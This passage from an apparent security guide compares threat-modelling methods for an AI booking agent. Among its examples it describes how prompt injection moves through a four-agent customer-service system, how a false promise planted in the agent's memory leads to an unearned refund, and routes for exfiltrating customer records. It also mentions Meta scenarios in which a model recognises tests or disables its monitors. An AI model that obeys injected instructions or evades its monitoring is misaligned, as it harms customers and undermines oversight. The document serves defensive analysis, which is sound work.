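Sindre and Opdahl advise against choosing defences at this stage. The requirements should state which misuses must be prevented, and the team can decide how to prevent them later, during design. The links between use and misuse also show a feature's full cost. A feature that is cheap to build may enable a misuse so expensive to prevent that the team should drop the feature. For the booking assistant, the cost of answering support email includes the cost of stopping strangers' emails from controlling the shell.

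After choosing its defences, the team repeats the exercise, because attackers will look for other openings. In *Misuse Cases Help to Elicit Non-Functional Requirements*, Alexander alternates between analysing use cases and misuse cases to find more detailed threats each time.

*Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* used workshops and interviews to study one commercial development team, and found the method easy to learn and use. However, a beginner can still write a misuse case that ignores the system being modelled. For example, "A hacker steals a password", answered by "use strong passwords", would fit almost any website, so it reveals nothing specific to the one being modelled.

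### Five zones and eight steps

Schneider, who used EchoLeak to criticise component-by-component reviews, has published a scenario method for agents. It divides an agent into five zones to show where an attack can enter and where it can go next. OWASP already has a catalogue of threats, so the zones are not another one. Schneider's 2026 talk, *Every Component Passed Review*, adds questions for the boundaries between zones. The table gives one question for each zone, slightly reworded.

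| Zone | In the booking assistant | Question at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Customer email, web pages, Telegram messages, tool descriptions | Does each input keep a label showing how far to trust it? |
| 2. Planning | Claude deciding what to do next | Does the agent get only the access that the current task needs? |
| 3. Tools | Shell, files, browser, messages | Does anything check a tool's output before the agent stores it? |
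| 4. Memory | Conversation history and long-term notes | Does each note record where it came from? |
| 5. Communication between agents | None, since there is only one agent | Can an agent that outsiders can reach give orders to a powerful one? |

The method has eight steps in three phases. The first three steps are for discovery, the next three turn the results into a formal model, and the last two test it.

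1. Assign each part of the system to a zone, and draw the data flows and trust boundaries.
2. List every entry point in each zone, including tool results, retrieved documents and messages from other agents.
3. Write a concrete story for each entry point and follow it through the zones. At each step, ask what could go wrong, what would prevent it, and what happens if that fails.
4. Turn the riskiest stories into attack trees.
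5. Label each node with the matching risk from OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which leads to recommended controls.
6. Choose specific controls with the help of AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that outside auditors certify.
7. Challenge every control with what-if questions.
8. Check each type of session for a dangerous combination of access, then check the whole model for gaps.

An attack tree that starts from "attacker compromises the agent" stays vague however many branches the team adds. Schneider therefore writes each goal as a user story, the format product teams use for ordinary features ("As a..., I want..., so that..."). The first part shows where the attack begins, the second gives the top of the tree, and the third gives the impact, which the team needs to rank risks. Each agent gets its own stories, some in which it is a rogue and others in which someone has hijacked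 it and turned it against its user, a case teams tend to forget.

Schneider adds that if nobody can attach a persona to a story, it is usually a worry rather than a threat. This test helps filter out vague fears, but it could also filter out accidents. Nobody wanted the booking assistant to cancel paid bookings, so that accident is hard to write as an "I want" story. Misuse cases handle accidents better, because Sindre and Opdahl's form allows for accidental misuse.

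Step 6 uses a table that OWASP published in May 2026 to link its ten risks to the requirements in AIUC-1. Schneider warns that a match in the table is only a candidate. For example, the table links a malicious tool supplier to a requirement to vet the companies that provide AI models, which does not oblige anyone to vet the author of a plugin. The booking assistant's developer could meet that requirement by checking Anthropic and still know nothing about whoever maintains the email plugin. If no requirement covers a control, the team records which attack the control blocks so nobody later removes it as unnecessary.

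In step 7, the team asks what happens if someone bypasses a control or sets it up wrongly, or if the attacker knows about it and adapts. Suppose a team approves a tool, stores a digital fingerprint of its description, and checks the fingerprint before every use. If the supplier changes what the tool does but not its description, the fingerprint still matches, so the team must also limit which passwords the tool can reach and where it can send data. Schneider deliberately has the team choose controls before this step, because the what-if questions need controls to test.

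Step 8 checks each type of session, meaning one run of the agent with its inputs and tools, for the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Schneider considers any session with all three vulnerable to a data leak, whatever the attack trees show. The remedy is to remove one of the three. Agents with memory need extra care because a session that reads customer email may save a note, and a later session that reads no email may then load it. If the team doesn't count the memory as untrusted content, it may wrongly pass the second session.

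### Four agents that each do their job

One of Schneider's published scenarios follows an attack through a customer service system with four agents. A triage agent reads customers' messages and routes them, a knowledge agent looks up information, a transaction agent changes accounts and moves money, and a supervisor agent coordinates the others and keeps the logs.

1. Inputs: a customer submits a support request with hidden instructions, perhaps in the details stored with an attached file.
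2. Planning: the triage agent treats the instructions as part of its task.
3. Communication: the triage agent sends the request to the knowledge agent and includes the attacker's instructions as context.
4. Communication: the knowledge agent finds genuine information and passes it to the transaction agent, along with the instructions.
5. Tools: the transaction agent assumes that its fellow agents have validated the request, and makes an unauthorised change to an account.
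6. Memory: the supervisor agent logs the change as legitimate. If the system shares stored context between customers, the instructions may also affect later requests.

No agent appears to misbehave. The triage agent routed a message, the knowledge agent retrieved information, and the transaction agent acted on a request that arrived through the proper channel. A monitor that checks whether each agent kept to its permitted actions would find no violation. Someone would notice the fault only by comparing the last action with the original request and seeing that a customer's question about opening hours led to a change to an account.

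Schneider slightly overstates the case in describing the attack as invisible to checks at a single point. Permission checks alone would miss the instructions in the triage agent's message, but a person reading the message might well notice them.

Schneider's proposed controls differ in how reliably they stop the attack. If every agent treats messages from other agents as untrusted, the attack could fail at step 3, 4 or 5, but a message filter can miss a well-written malicious instruction. Monitoring across all four agents can reveal the unusual sequence, though perhaps only after the money has gone.

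Schneider would also stop the triage agent from giving orders directly to the transaction agent. That would not be enough in this scenario, because the instructions travel through the knowledge agent. The restriction has to apply to the customer's text whichever agent passes it on. For example, the transaction agent could accept only a form with fixed fields for the type of change and the amount, while ordinary code fills in the account number from the customer's login. The attacker could then not reach other people's accounts, but could still ask for an undeserved refund.

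Human approval of sensitive changes can catch that refund too, if the approver sees the whole chain from the original request. Schneider asks what happens if approvers get tired and accept everything, and suggests automatically increasing scrutiny when they approve more than 95% of requests. Schneider gives no evidence for this figure, and an honest approver would exceed it whenever nearly all the requests are genuine.

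The scenario also shows where a system that passes an audit would still be exposed. According to Schneider, the July 2026 version of AIUC-1 lists signed messages between agents as optional. Signing would not stop this attack, because a signature only proves that a message came from the triage agent, and in this attack it did. The standard still does not require a switch that shuts down a compromised agent, or isolation between the agent that plans and the one that acts.

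Schneider made up this scenario to illustrate the method. The method comes from experience in security reviews, and Schneider does not report a trial against other methods. A 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues, which Schneider cites, found that users understood attack-defence trees and considered them useful. This supports step 4 but not the zones or the stories.

### A false promise in the booking assistant's memory

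Suppose the booking assistant's platform gives no refund for cancellations on the day of the booking. A story in Schneider's form might be: "As a dishonest customer, I want the agent to remember a promise that nobody made, so that it refunds me against the rules."

1. In March, the customer emails a harmless question about an invoice. The email also thanks the developer for agreeing on the phone that this customer can always cancel free of charge. There was no such call.
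2. The agent answers the question. The email contains no hidden text and no command.
3. The agent saves a note in its long-term memory that this customer may cancel free of charge at any time.
4. In May, the customer cancels on the day and asks for the money back. The agent searches its memory and finds the note, which doesn't show that the claim came from the customer.
5. The agent uses the shell to mark the booking as refundable in the database, and the payment process sends the money.

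Claude might well question the claim in March, so the developer would have to test the scenario with different wordings. But the scenario connects things the other approaches list separately. The asset list includes the memory and the database, and the attacker profile includes a malicious customer, but neither would lead a reviewer to consider two ordinary emails sent two months apart. A reviewer who looked only at the May email would find an honest-looking request and an agent that followed its notes.

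The what-if questions quickly show weaknesses in the obvious controls.

| Control | What if...? | Improved control |
|---|---|---|
| Every note records its source | The agent drops the source when it summarises old notes? | Ordinary code attaches the source, and the model cannot edit it |
| The developer confirms each refund in Telegram | The developer approves without checking? | The request shows the written terms and the original email |
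| Small refunds need no confirmation | The customer makes many small claims? | A monthly limit for each customer |

The lethal trifecta check would not find this attack, because the check is for leaks and no private data leaves the system. A team that relies on the check alone can still lose money through an agent that is allowed to spend it.

### Features that work as designed

The false promise exploits the agent's ability to remember customers and issue refunds, both of which the developer wants. James calls this malicious use of intended function. Other examples are using a password-reset page to fill a stranger's inbox with reset messages, entering invented friends in a referral scheme, and working around an API's usage limits to copy a company's data.

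A vulnerability scanner looks for known flaws in software, so it reports nothing when a feature works as designed. James has seen clients spend large sums on security products and still lose revenue to people who abused a legitimate feature, and considers such abuse the area where traditional security teams fail worst.

A team can look for such abuse by writing a malicious counterpart to each user story. James recommends starting before anyone builds the feature, then using fraud figures to update the stories once it is in use. The resulting controls are often business rules, such as limiting how often a customer can repeat an action or refusing to carry out step three until step two has succeeded. These rules also create friction for honest customers, so the business has to decide how much it will accept.

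James finds language models very effective at this work and suggests giving one a product specification and asking how a malicious user could exploit it. This is only a practitioner's impression, but the technique could help a solo developer with no colleagues to consult.

An agent's intended function is much harder to define. A password-reset page does one thing, whereas the booking assistant may run any command the developer could. A database command that is routine when the developer asks for it is fraudulent when a customer's false claim led to it. To tell the two cases apart, the team has to know who caused the action and why, which is the kind of information a scenario contains.

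### Harm that an AI helps to cause, or causes itself

Companies that build the most capable models, and government bodies that test them, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also use scenarios to work out what harm a model could cause or help someone to cause. The booking assistant's developer worries that a customer might trick Claude, while Anthropic must also consider whether one of its own customers could use Claude to attack a power grid.

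According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers typically start these scenarios from the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. They can identify these outcomes by studying past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. They also state what skills, tools and resources each attack would need, and consider attackers from novices to advanced, persistent groups.

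Scenario-centric approaches start from a harmful outcome and work back to what the model would have to be able to do to cause it. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that Google defines each of its critical capability levels this way, as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

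Meta publishes more of the reasoning. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. The framework's scenario about scams is the easiest to follow.

1. The outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from fraud, extortion and scams.
2. In the threat scenario, criminals use AI to automate much of the work of a scam. The AI picks victims, invents a personality, gains each victim's trust and moves the money, for much less time or cost than criminals could manage without advanced AI.
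3. The enabling capabilities include running tens of thousands of realistic accounts on different platforms, and moving money through chains of accounts while avoiding controls on money laundering.
4. To design the tests, experts study how scams work today and identify the biggest bottlenecks. Meta then tests whether the model could remove them.
5. If releasing the model could contribute substantially to the scenario, Meta rates the risk as high. It will then release the model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

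Traced forwards, the model creates the accounts, the accounts reach the victims, the victims pay, and the model launders the money.

The search for bottlenecks is the most useful part of this process. A test of whether a model writes persuasive messages would show little if scammers already have plenty of persuasive writers but struggle to launder what they steal. But outsiders cannot judge how well Meta has searched for bottlenecks. Meta publishes a numerical limit for simple hacking challenges, where a model stays in the "moderate or lower" category if its chance of success within ten attempts is below 75% in every type of challenge. It gives no such figure for scams, and it withholds the detailed steps of all its scenarios while it works out how to balance openness and security.

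Meta also limits which scenarios count. An outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to achieve today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond repair. Harms that build up slowly can fail the last requirement, and Meta handles those through other processes. Scams take money from one victim at a time, so it isn't obvious how this scenario meets that requirement.

For harm that an AI itself causes, Meta starts from the failure of two controls, assessing a model before release and monitoring it in use, rather than trying to imagine the final catastrophe. In one scenario, a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour after release, for example because the model can recognise a test and adapts its answers. In another, the model disables or corrupts the systems that monitor it. Meta chose this approach because many routes to catastrophe pass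 through the same few failures, so the company can test for those failures without predicting every catastrophe. This resembles the search for choke points in attack trees.

These scenarios can determine how a company develops and releases a model. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at this level needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

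OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's assessment of such risks to laws in California and the European Union. Meta's framework says workshops on certain catastrophic risks must include government officials, because only they have the necessary knowledge.

### Imagination, vividness and when to stop

A team can only analyse the scenarios it thinks of. Sindre and Opdahl noted that analysts need to be as creative as the criminals, and Meta concedes that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. Past attacks help prompt ideas, but they draw attention to what has already happened. The scenarios also depend on who takes part. Someone who answers customers' complaints would probably think of the false promise about refunds before a network engineer did.

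Schneider's list of entry points reduces this dependence on inspiration. Once "email attachments" is on the list, the team has to write a story about attachments even if nobody was worried about them. The list does not cover what the attacker would want, though, so the team may be satisfied with a story about stealing records through an attachment and never ask whether an attachment could contain a forged invoice.

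Vivid scenarios also draw attention away from dull ones. Detail makes a scenario easier to picture, but each extra step that must succeed makes it less likely to happen. An attack with five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, has about a 33% chance of succeeding overall (0.8⁵). A team might spend an afternoon on an attack that passes through four agents and never discuss an untested backup. In the case of the booking assistant, one badly written command is enough to cancel paid bookings by mistake. Schneider tells teams to rank their scenarios by impact and likelihood, but the ranking leaves out any scenario that nobody has suggested.

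Scenario-based threat modelling also has no clear stopping point. STRIDE per element produces a fixed number of questions for a given diagram, whereas a team can always write another scenario. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the eight claims it argues for in its assessment of the risk from misaligned models, whose aims conflict with what their developers intended. A small business could make a similar argument in a paragraph that records which entry points it covered and why it stopped there.

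Schneider's answer is to finish by comparing the results with MAESTRO's seven layers and OWASP's four factors for agents. If no scenario involves a layer, the team has found a gap. The false promise scenario involves the agent's memory, its software and its customers, but not the evaluation and monitoring layer. That gap might lead the developer to write a much duller scenario, in which a customer reports missing bookings after three weeks and no log shows which commands the agent ran.

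The check is less informative when it finds no gap. One story is enough to tick off a layer, and a long one can tick off several. The theft of customer records by email and the false promise about refunds pass through many of the same layers, so the check would not prompt a team that had written only the first to write the second. Because the layers describe technology, they are also a poor guide to weak refund rules or a developer who approves requests without reading them. They help even less with Meta's scam scenario, where much of the harm is money taken from the bank accounts of people who may never have used the model.

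## What does starting from risk reveal and miss?

Risk-centric threat modelling starts with the losses that would hurt the business most and ends with a ranked list of risks. Lists of assets and scenarios can leave the developer of the booking assistant with twenty problems and no idea which to fix first. A risk-centric team ranks them by judging how bad each loss would be and how likely it is, and the likelihood is the harder of the two to judge.

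### PASTA's seven stages

The best-known risk-centric method is PASTA (Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis), which Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana described in their book *Risk Centric Threat Modeling* (2015). *PASTA Threat Modeling*, a textbook chapter from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, presents PASTA as an alternative to Microsoft's method and maps its stages onto Microsoft's. The table applies PASTA's seven stages to the booking assistant.

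| Stage | What the team produces | For the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Business and security aims, legal duties, data to protect | Keep taking bookings, answer support email promptly, obey privacy law |
| 2. Technical scope | A list of the technology involved | OpenClaw, the email plugin, Claude's API, Telegram, the workstation, the database |
| 3. Decomposition | A diagram with flows and trust boundaries | Customer email and the developer's messages meet in one prompt |
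| 4. Threat analysis | Likely attackers and their techniques | A dishonest customer who uses prompt injection |
| 5. Weaknesses | Flaws that those threats could exploit | The sandbox is off, and nobody confirms the agent's commands |
| 6. Attack modelling | Attack trees and simulated attacks | Test emails sent to a copy of the system |
| 7. Risk and impact | Ranked risks, countermeasures, residual risk | Which control to add first, and what risk remains |

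PASTA relies on other methods for much of its content. *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling*, from UcedaVélez's consultancy VerSprite, calls it "connective tissue" between standards. The first stage draws on a business impact analysis, the fourth on MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, the fifth on public records of known flaws, and the sixth on attack trees. Quantitative risk models come in at the end.

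Some of these inputs need changing for an AI system. In stage 4, a team would add ATLAS to ATT&CK. In stage 5, the team has to add the weakness that Claude might obey instructions in a customer's email, because the public records list only particular flaws such as EchoLeak.

Stage 6 also takes more work, because the model's answers vary. Suppose the developer sends 50 test emails and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be almost 6%, since at that rate 50 straight failures would happen about one time in twenty. A business that receives thousands of support emails should not treat this result as proof of safety.

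According to VerSprite's *PASTA vs. Other Threat Modeling Methodologies*, the team assesses "viable attack scenarios" in stage 7 and prioritises countermeasures by their business consequences. Because both this wording and the method's name are framed around attacks, a team that uses PASTA on an agent has to add accidents deliberately.

### Combining likelihood and impact

The last stage combines likelihood and impact, as NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) does. That guide also inspired MATRA, the method that Van hamme and colleagues apply to the booking assistant. For an attack, the guide divides likelihood into the chance that someone attempts it and the chance that the attempt does harm.

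NIST prescribes no formula for combining these ratings. In the guide, "likelihood" means a score based on evidence and expert judgement, not a statistical probability.

MATRA rates likelihood and impact each as low (1), moderate (2) or high (3) and multiplies the two numbers. It labels the result very low (1), low (2), moderate (3 or 4), high (6) or very high (9). The example table in NIST's guide uses five levels of likelihood and impact instead of three, and it can give the same pair of ratings a different label.

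| Likelihood | Impact | Risk in MATRA | Risk in NIST's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very high (9) | High |
| Moderate | High | High (6) | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate (3) | Low |

A developer could rate the same residual risk "moderate" under MATRA and "low" under NIST's table, so readers need to know which table a rating came from.

### The theft of customer records

MATRA could also count as asset-centric, because Van hamme and colleagues begin with assets and ask the business how bad it would be to lose the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each. They derive nine impact scenarios from the answers, such as the theft of customer records. They then draw an attack tree for each scenario they score, with alternative attack vectors under each objective.

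Each vector gets two ratings. The first, capability fit, is high if the attacker has the skill the vector needs, moderate if the attacker falls one level short, and low if two levels short. The second is the likelihood that the vector succeeds against the existing controls. The published table for combining them is equivalent to counting low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, then adding the two ratings. A total of 2 or 3 is low, 4 is moderate, and 5 or 6 is high.

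The likelihoods of the vectors then determine the risk of the whole scenario:

1. Within each objective, take the highest vector likelihood, because an attacker will choose the easiest route.
2. Across the objectives, take the lowest of these results, because the attacker has to achieve all of them.
3. Multiply by the impact.

The malicious customer has two objectives, which are to manipulate the agent and to get the records out. The impact is high (3) because leaking personal data has legal consequences. The table covers three ways to get the records out. It omits the link that the developer would have to click, which is no more likely to work than the image.

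| Configuration | Manipulate the agent | Get the records out | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 3 | Shell 3, email 3, image 3; highest 3 | Lowest of 3 and 3 = 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Container with no network | 3 | Shell 1, email 3, image 3; highest 3 | Lowest of 3 and 3 = 3 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Container, recipient allow-list and output cleaning | 3 | Shell 1, email 1, image 1; highest 1 | Lowest of 3 and 1 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

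The isolated container blocks the shell route, but the risk stays at 9 because the customer can use email or an image instead. NIST calls this kind of switch "threat shifting". The risk falls only when the developer blocks the other routes too. The rating for manipulating the agent stays at 3 throughout, because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails.

The final score of 3 depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that the allow-list closes the email route, but the list has to include customers, and this attacker is a customer. If the email route stays at 3, the risk is still 9.

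The other assumption concerns the skill the attack needs. Van hamme and colleagues give the customer low skill, and under their tables a blocked route gets a low likelihood only if it needs at least moderate skill. If asking the agent to email the records needs only low skill, the capability fit is 3 and the total is 3 + 1 = 4, which means a moderate likelihood. The risk after all the controls would then be 2 × 3 = 6. They write that the attack takes no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message, so 6 is at least as defensible as 3.

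### A wrong command with no attacker

Van hamme and colleagues score accidents in the same way as attacks. For paid bookings to be cancelled by mistake, the model must write a wrong command and the command must change the data. They rate the first as moderate (2) and the second as high (3), because the agent can write to the live database and nobody checks its commands. They take the lower rating, 2, and multiply it by the high impact (3), which gives a risk of 6.

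If the agent uses a read-only database account, the second rating falls to 1. The lowest rating is then 1, so the risk is 1 × 3 = 3. The isolated container would make no difference, because the agent needs to reach the database to do its work.

A read-only account also prevents the agent from cancelling the unpaid bookings, which the developer wanted it to do. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that the database hold each change until a person confirms it. A developer who expected to cancel 60 bookings and saw that the command affected 4,000 would probably not confirm it.

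The score of 6 depends on two choices that other analysts might make differently. For attacks, a rating of 2 with no controls in place gives 2 + 3 = 5, which counts as high. The same rule would make the risk from the model's error 9. But for accidents, the rating can't exceed the inherent likelihood of the error, so it stays at 2. This is sensible because a lack of controls doesn't make the model err more often.

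The other choice is to give each scenario the highest impact rating from any source. In their table of business impacts, Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental corruption of the database as only moderate and deliberate corruption as high, so the accident is scored with the high impact. With its own moderate rating, the accident's risk would be 2 × 2 = 4 by default and 1 × 2 = 2 with the read-only account.

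The developer can count accidents, which helps in estimating their risk. On NIST's example scale, an error is moderately likely if it happens between one and ten times a year, and highly likely if it happens between ten and a hundred times. Suppose the agent changes the database 1,000 times a year. If one change in 200 is wrong, the developer can expect five errors a year, which is moderate. If one in 50 is wrong, the developer can expect 20, which is high. Because the rating depends on the number of errors per year, it can also rise when the developer uses the agent more, even if the model is no less accurate.

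The same database needs different protection against an attack on its availability. Van hamme and colleagues rate the risk that a competitor takes the booking site offline with a resource-intensive query at 9. They reduce it to 3 by limiting how long a query may run, rejecting queries estimated to need too many resources, and capping the number of connections. A read-only account would not help, because the query only reads data.

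### How the rule can understate risk

Van hamme and colleagues warn that their rule may understate risk when several moderately likely paths interact. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are three paths to get the records out, each with an independent 40% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. The rule takes the highest single rating, so three such paths get the same rating as one.

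Taking the lowest rating across objectives causes the opposite error: it overstates the attacker's chance of success. If two independent objectives each have a 50% chance of success, an attacker achieves both only 25% of the time, but the rule would give 50%. In general, the chance that at least one route works is no lower than the chance that the best route works, and the chance of achieving every objective is no higher than the chance of achieving the hardest one.

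These errors may not cancel out. An agent that has accepted a customer's instruction to look up the records will probably also accept an instruction to send them. The customer tends to achieve both objectives or neither, so taking the lowest rating overstates the risk only slightly. But the rule doesn't account for the fact that the customer can keep trying different routes and wordings.

As a partial remedy, Van hamme and colleagues also look at the full attack surface, meaning every feasible vector. This shows that the isolated container has closed a route even though the score is still 9. A developer who relied on the score alone might think the container was wasted effort, although the final reduction depends on it.

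Adding up risks across scenarios causes further problems. NIST notes that the total risk may exceed the worst-case rating for each risk if several risks occur together or one keeps recurring. For example, a small business might survive one month of wrong refunds but go under after three.

### A law firm simulates its losses

Some teams estimate losses in money instead of using three levels. In the law-firm trial described earlier, von der Assen and colleagues used their tool ThreatFinderAI to estimate how much the firm might lose by using a language model to draft objection letters. The firm thought all the suggested controls were feasible, including removing names from prompts and checking every letter, but expected some failures. Failing to anonymise data could lead to a fine and lost customers, and missing a copyrighted passage could lead to a legal dispute.

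For each type of loss, the tool's inputs were the lowest and highest number of events, the lowest and highest cost per event, and a level of confidence in these estimates. It modelled the number of events with a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen at a given average rate. It modelled the cost with a log-normal distribution, which is never negative and allows for a few very large losses. It then ran 100,000 simulations, drawing from both distributions, and produced a range of results.

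The tool's "expected" loss is the median, so half the simulated losses were higher. A fifth were higher than the "pessimistic" figure. The table compares the published results with two simple calculations from the firm's own estimates. All amounts are in Swiss francs (CHF).

| | Data protection fine | Customer losses | Legal dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in ten years | 0–2 | 0–5 | 0–1 |
| Cost per event | 10,000–100,000 | 100,000–500,000 | 200,000–300,000 |
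| Product of the midpoints | 55,000 | 750,000 | 125,000 |
| Published median | 139,647 | 1,822,151 | 292,027 |
| Product of the upper limits | 200,000 | 2,500,000 | 300,000 |
| Published pessimistic figure | 233,629 | 2,667,088 | 582,141 |

For customer losses, multiplying the midpoints of 2.5 events and CHF 300,000 gives CHF 750,000. The published median is 2.4 times as high. The firm would need about six losses of CHF 300,000 to reach that median, but it estimated at most five events.

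Multiplying the midpoints is only a rough check, but the shape of the distributions does not explain the gap. If the range from CHF 100,000 to CHF 500,000 covers the middle 90% of a log-normal distribution, the average cost is about CHF 252,000. This is below the midpoint of CHF 300,000, so using the average widens the gap.

The pessimistic figures are also suspicious. All three exceed the product of the upper limits, and the figure for the legal dispute is almost twice that product. The firm had 90% or 95% confidence in its ranges, so losses above the product should be rare. Yet a fifth of the simulated losses were higher than even the pessimistic figures. Von der Assen and colleagues do not give the formula that turns a range and a confidence level into a Poisson rate, so a reader cannot tell where the extra losses come from.

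They also call the result an "annualized" loss, although the estimated numbers of events cover ten years. If the median for customer losses is a ten-year total, it comes to about CHF 182,000 a year. If it is annual, the firm would lose about CHF 18 million in ten years, more than seven times the cost of five events at the highest price. The ten-year reading fits the inputs better, so a manager who took the label literally would overstate the yearly loss tenfold.

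The 100,000 simulations make the result more stable, but they cannot correct a poor estimate or a wrong event rate. Von der Assen and colleagues accept that nobody can prove the estimates correct with so little data on AI risks. Before relying on such a figure, a team should at least multiply the midpoints, check which period the result covers, and find out how the tool set the event rate.

The exercise was still useful to the firm, because discussing the loss of customers suggested a response that a search for technical flaws would probably have missed. The firm could let customers choose between a cheaper service that uses the model and a more expensive one that relies entirely on human experts, an idea that didn't require the simulated figure in francs. Customers who chose the cheaper service would know about the model, so fewer might leave after a mistake.

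### Asking for likelihoods that nobody knows

Shostack objects to asking teams for such estimates. On the Shostack + Friends Blog, he criticises AI guidance that sets readers tasks they cannot complete, such as "Estimate the likelihood that an attacker will...". The reader may know no more about the answer than the people who wrote the guidance. The developer of the booking assistant, for instance, cannot know how many customers will attempt a prompt injection next year.

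Van hamme and colleagues avoid part of this problem. Once they have chosen the attackers, they rate only whether each one has the skill for the attack and whether the controls would stop it. A developer can investigate both. But the resulting score is closer to the likelihood that an attempted attack succeeds, so an attack that customers attempt weekly can score the same as one they attempt once a decade.

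They also defend coarse ratings because other people can inspect them. Each node of the attack tree has its own rating, so a colleague can dispute one without rejecting the whole analysis. In the allow-list example, anyone who knows that the attacker is a customer can challenge the low rating for email and recalculate the risk. NIST similarly recommends writing a reason next to each rating, because experts who rely on their own experience may reach very different results.

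This reply is reasonable for choosing between controls, but it doesn't make the scores accurate, because three people can agree on and record a "moderate" rating that is wrong. The numbers also look more precise than they are. A fall from 9 to 3 reflects only one rating changing from high to low, so it doesn't mean the risk is a third of what it was. Red-team results or the agent's logs would be better evidence, and Van hamme and colleagues suggest using both to improve their ratings.

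### DREAD and a score for agents

Microsoft's DREAD was an earlier attempt to rank threats by number. The team rates each threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then usually averages the ratings. Shostack complained that the scales were undefined, and averaging can also give a disastrous threat a low rank. A threat rated 10, 2, 2, 2 and 2 averages 3.6, so it ranks below one rated 4 on everything, even if the 10 means losing the whole business.

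OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for agents, and released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts from a flaw's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the kind of severity score that EchoLeak received, and adds points for features of the agent that could make the flaw more harmful.

OWASP lists ten such features, including autonomy, powerful tools, long-term memory and the ability to change its own code or settings. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1. If *C* is the CVSS score, *F* the sum of the ten ratings, *T* a factor for how far attackers have developed the exploit, and *M* a factor for mitigation, the formula is:

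AIVSS = (*C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T*) × *M*

Suppose the email plugin has a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0. The booking assistant might score 1 each for autonomy, tools, natural-language control, variable behaviour, memory and self-modification, 0.5 each for its use of context and incomplete logs, and 0 for changing identity and working with other agents, which adds up to 7. With the default exploit factor of 0.97 and no mitigation (*M* = 1), the flaw gains 4 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 2.7 points, for a total of 8.7, which counts as high.

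If the developer has to approve every action, the autonomy rating falls from 1 to 0, but the total falls only to 8.3, which is still high. Approval might stop the attack completely, but this part of the formula gives it no more weight than any other feature. The developer could also treat approval as a strong mitigation and multiply the score by 0.67, which would lower it to 5.6, or medium. The result therefore depends heavily on where the assessor enters the control.

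AIVSS accounts for mitigation by multiplying a flaw's score by a factor of at least 0.67, so no mitigation can reduce the score by more than a third. OWASP justifies this limit by the unpredictability of agents, but calls the figure provisional and may revise it as organisations report results. The multiplication can also reduce the score below the flaw's CVSS score, which OWASP says is the minimum. In one of OWASP's examples, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 gets an AIVSS score of 9.9, but strong mitigation would reduce that to 6.6.

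OWASP tells users not to average scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, because both are critical. When a minor flaw gets a high score, it recommends restricting the agent rather than only patching the flaw. For the booking assistant, this is much the same advice as MATRA's. However, the formula still adds up ten rough ratings as if each step were equal.

Accidents are harder to score this way. OWASP's list of risks includes an agent that misreads an instruction to clear a cache as one to delete everything on the disk. But the formula requires a CVSS score, which depends partly on the access an attacker needs. The mistaken cancellation of paid bookings starts with a legitimate request from the owner, so the assessor would have to invent an attacker to score it. OWASP is also working on a decision tree for choosing a response, intended for use alongside the scores.

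### Losses that the business does not count

A ranking by business loss is only useful if the losses differ. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact as high in eight of their nine scenarios, so the order depends almost entirely on likelihood, the less certain of the two ratings. The developer could separate the eight by asking for more detail, such as how many days the business could survive without its booking site.

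Risk ratings also depend on how the impact question is worded. MATRA rates the *business* impact of each compromise, and the theft of customer records scores high because of its regulatory consequences. In a country with weak privacy law, the same theft might score lower, although the customers would suffer just as much. NIST's examples of impact are broader and include identity theft, injury and damage to other organisations. A team can use them to include people whose losses cost the company nothing.

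An early ranking can also hide a risk that matters mainly because it leads to another. Van hamme and colleagues rate the poisoning of the agent's memory as moderate, the only one of the nine scenarios they rate below high, so its risk cannot exceed 3 × 2 = 6. Yet the false promise about refunds begins as a note in that memory and ends in a wrongful payment. A team that had set memory aside as a lesser risk might never trace the note to the payment.

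NIST warns that an assessment's starting point can bias its results and leave some risks unidentified. It recommends a second look from a different starting point, such as adding a search for threats to an assessment that began with impacts. For the booking assistant, the second look could start from the support email and follow the customer's words into the agent's memory, whatever impact rating the memory had received.

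## Do the approaches find different threats, and is one better?

The table compares the five analyses of the booking assistant. For each approach, the last column lists threats that a team using only that approach could easily miss.

| Approach | First question | Input needed | Main threats found | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
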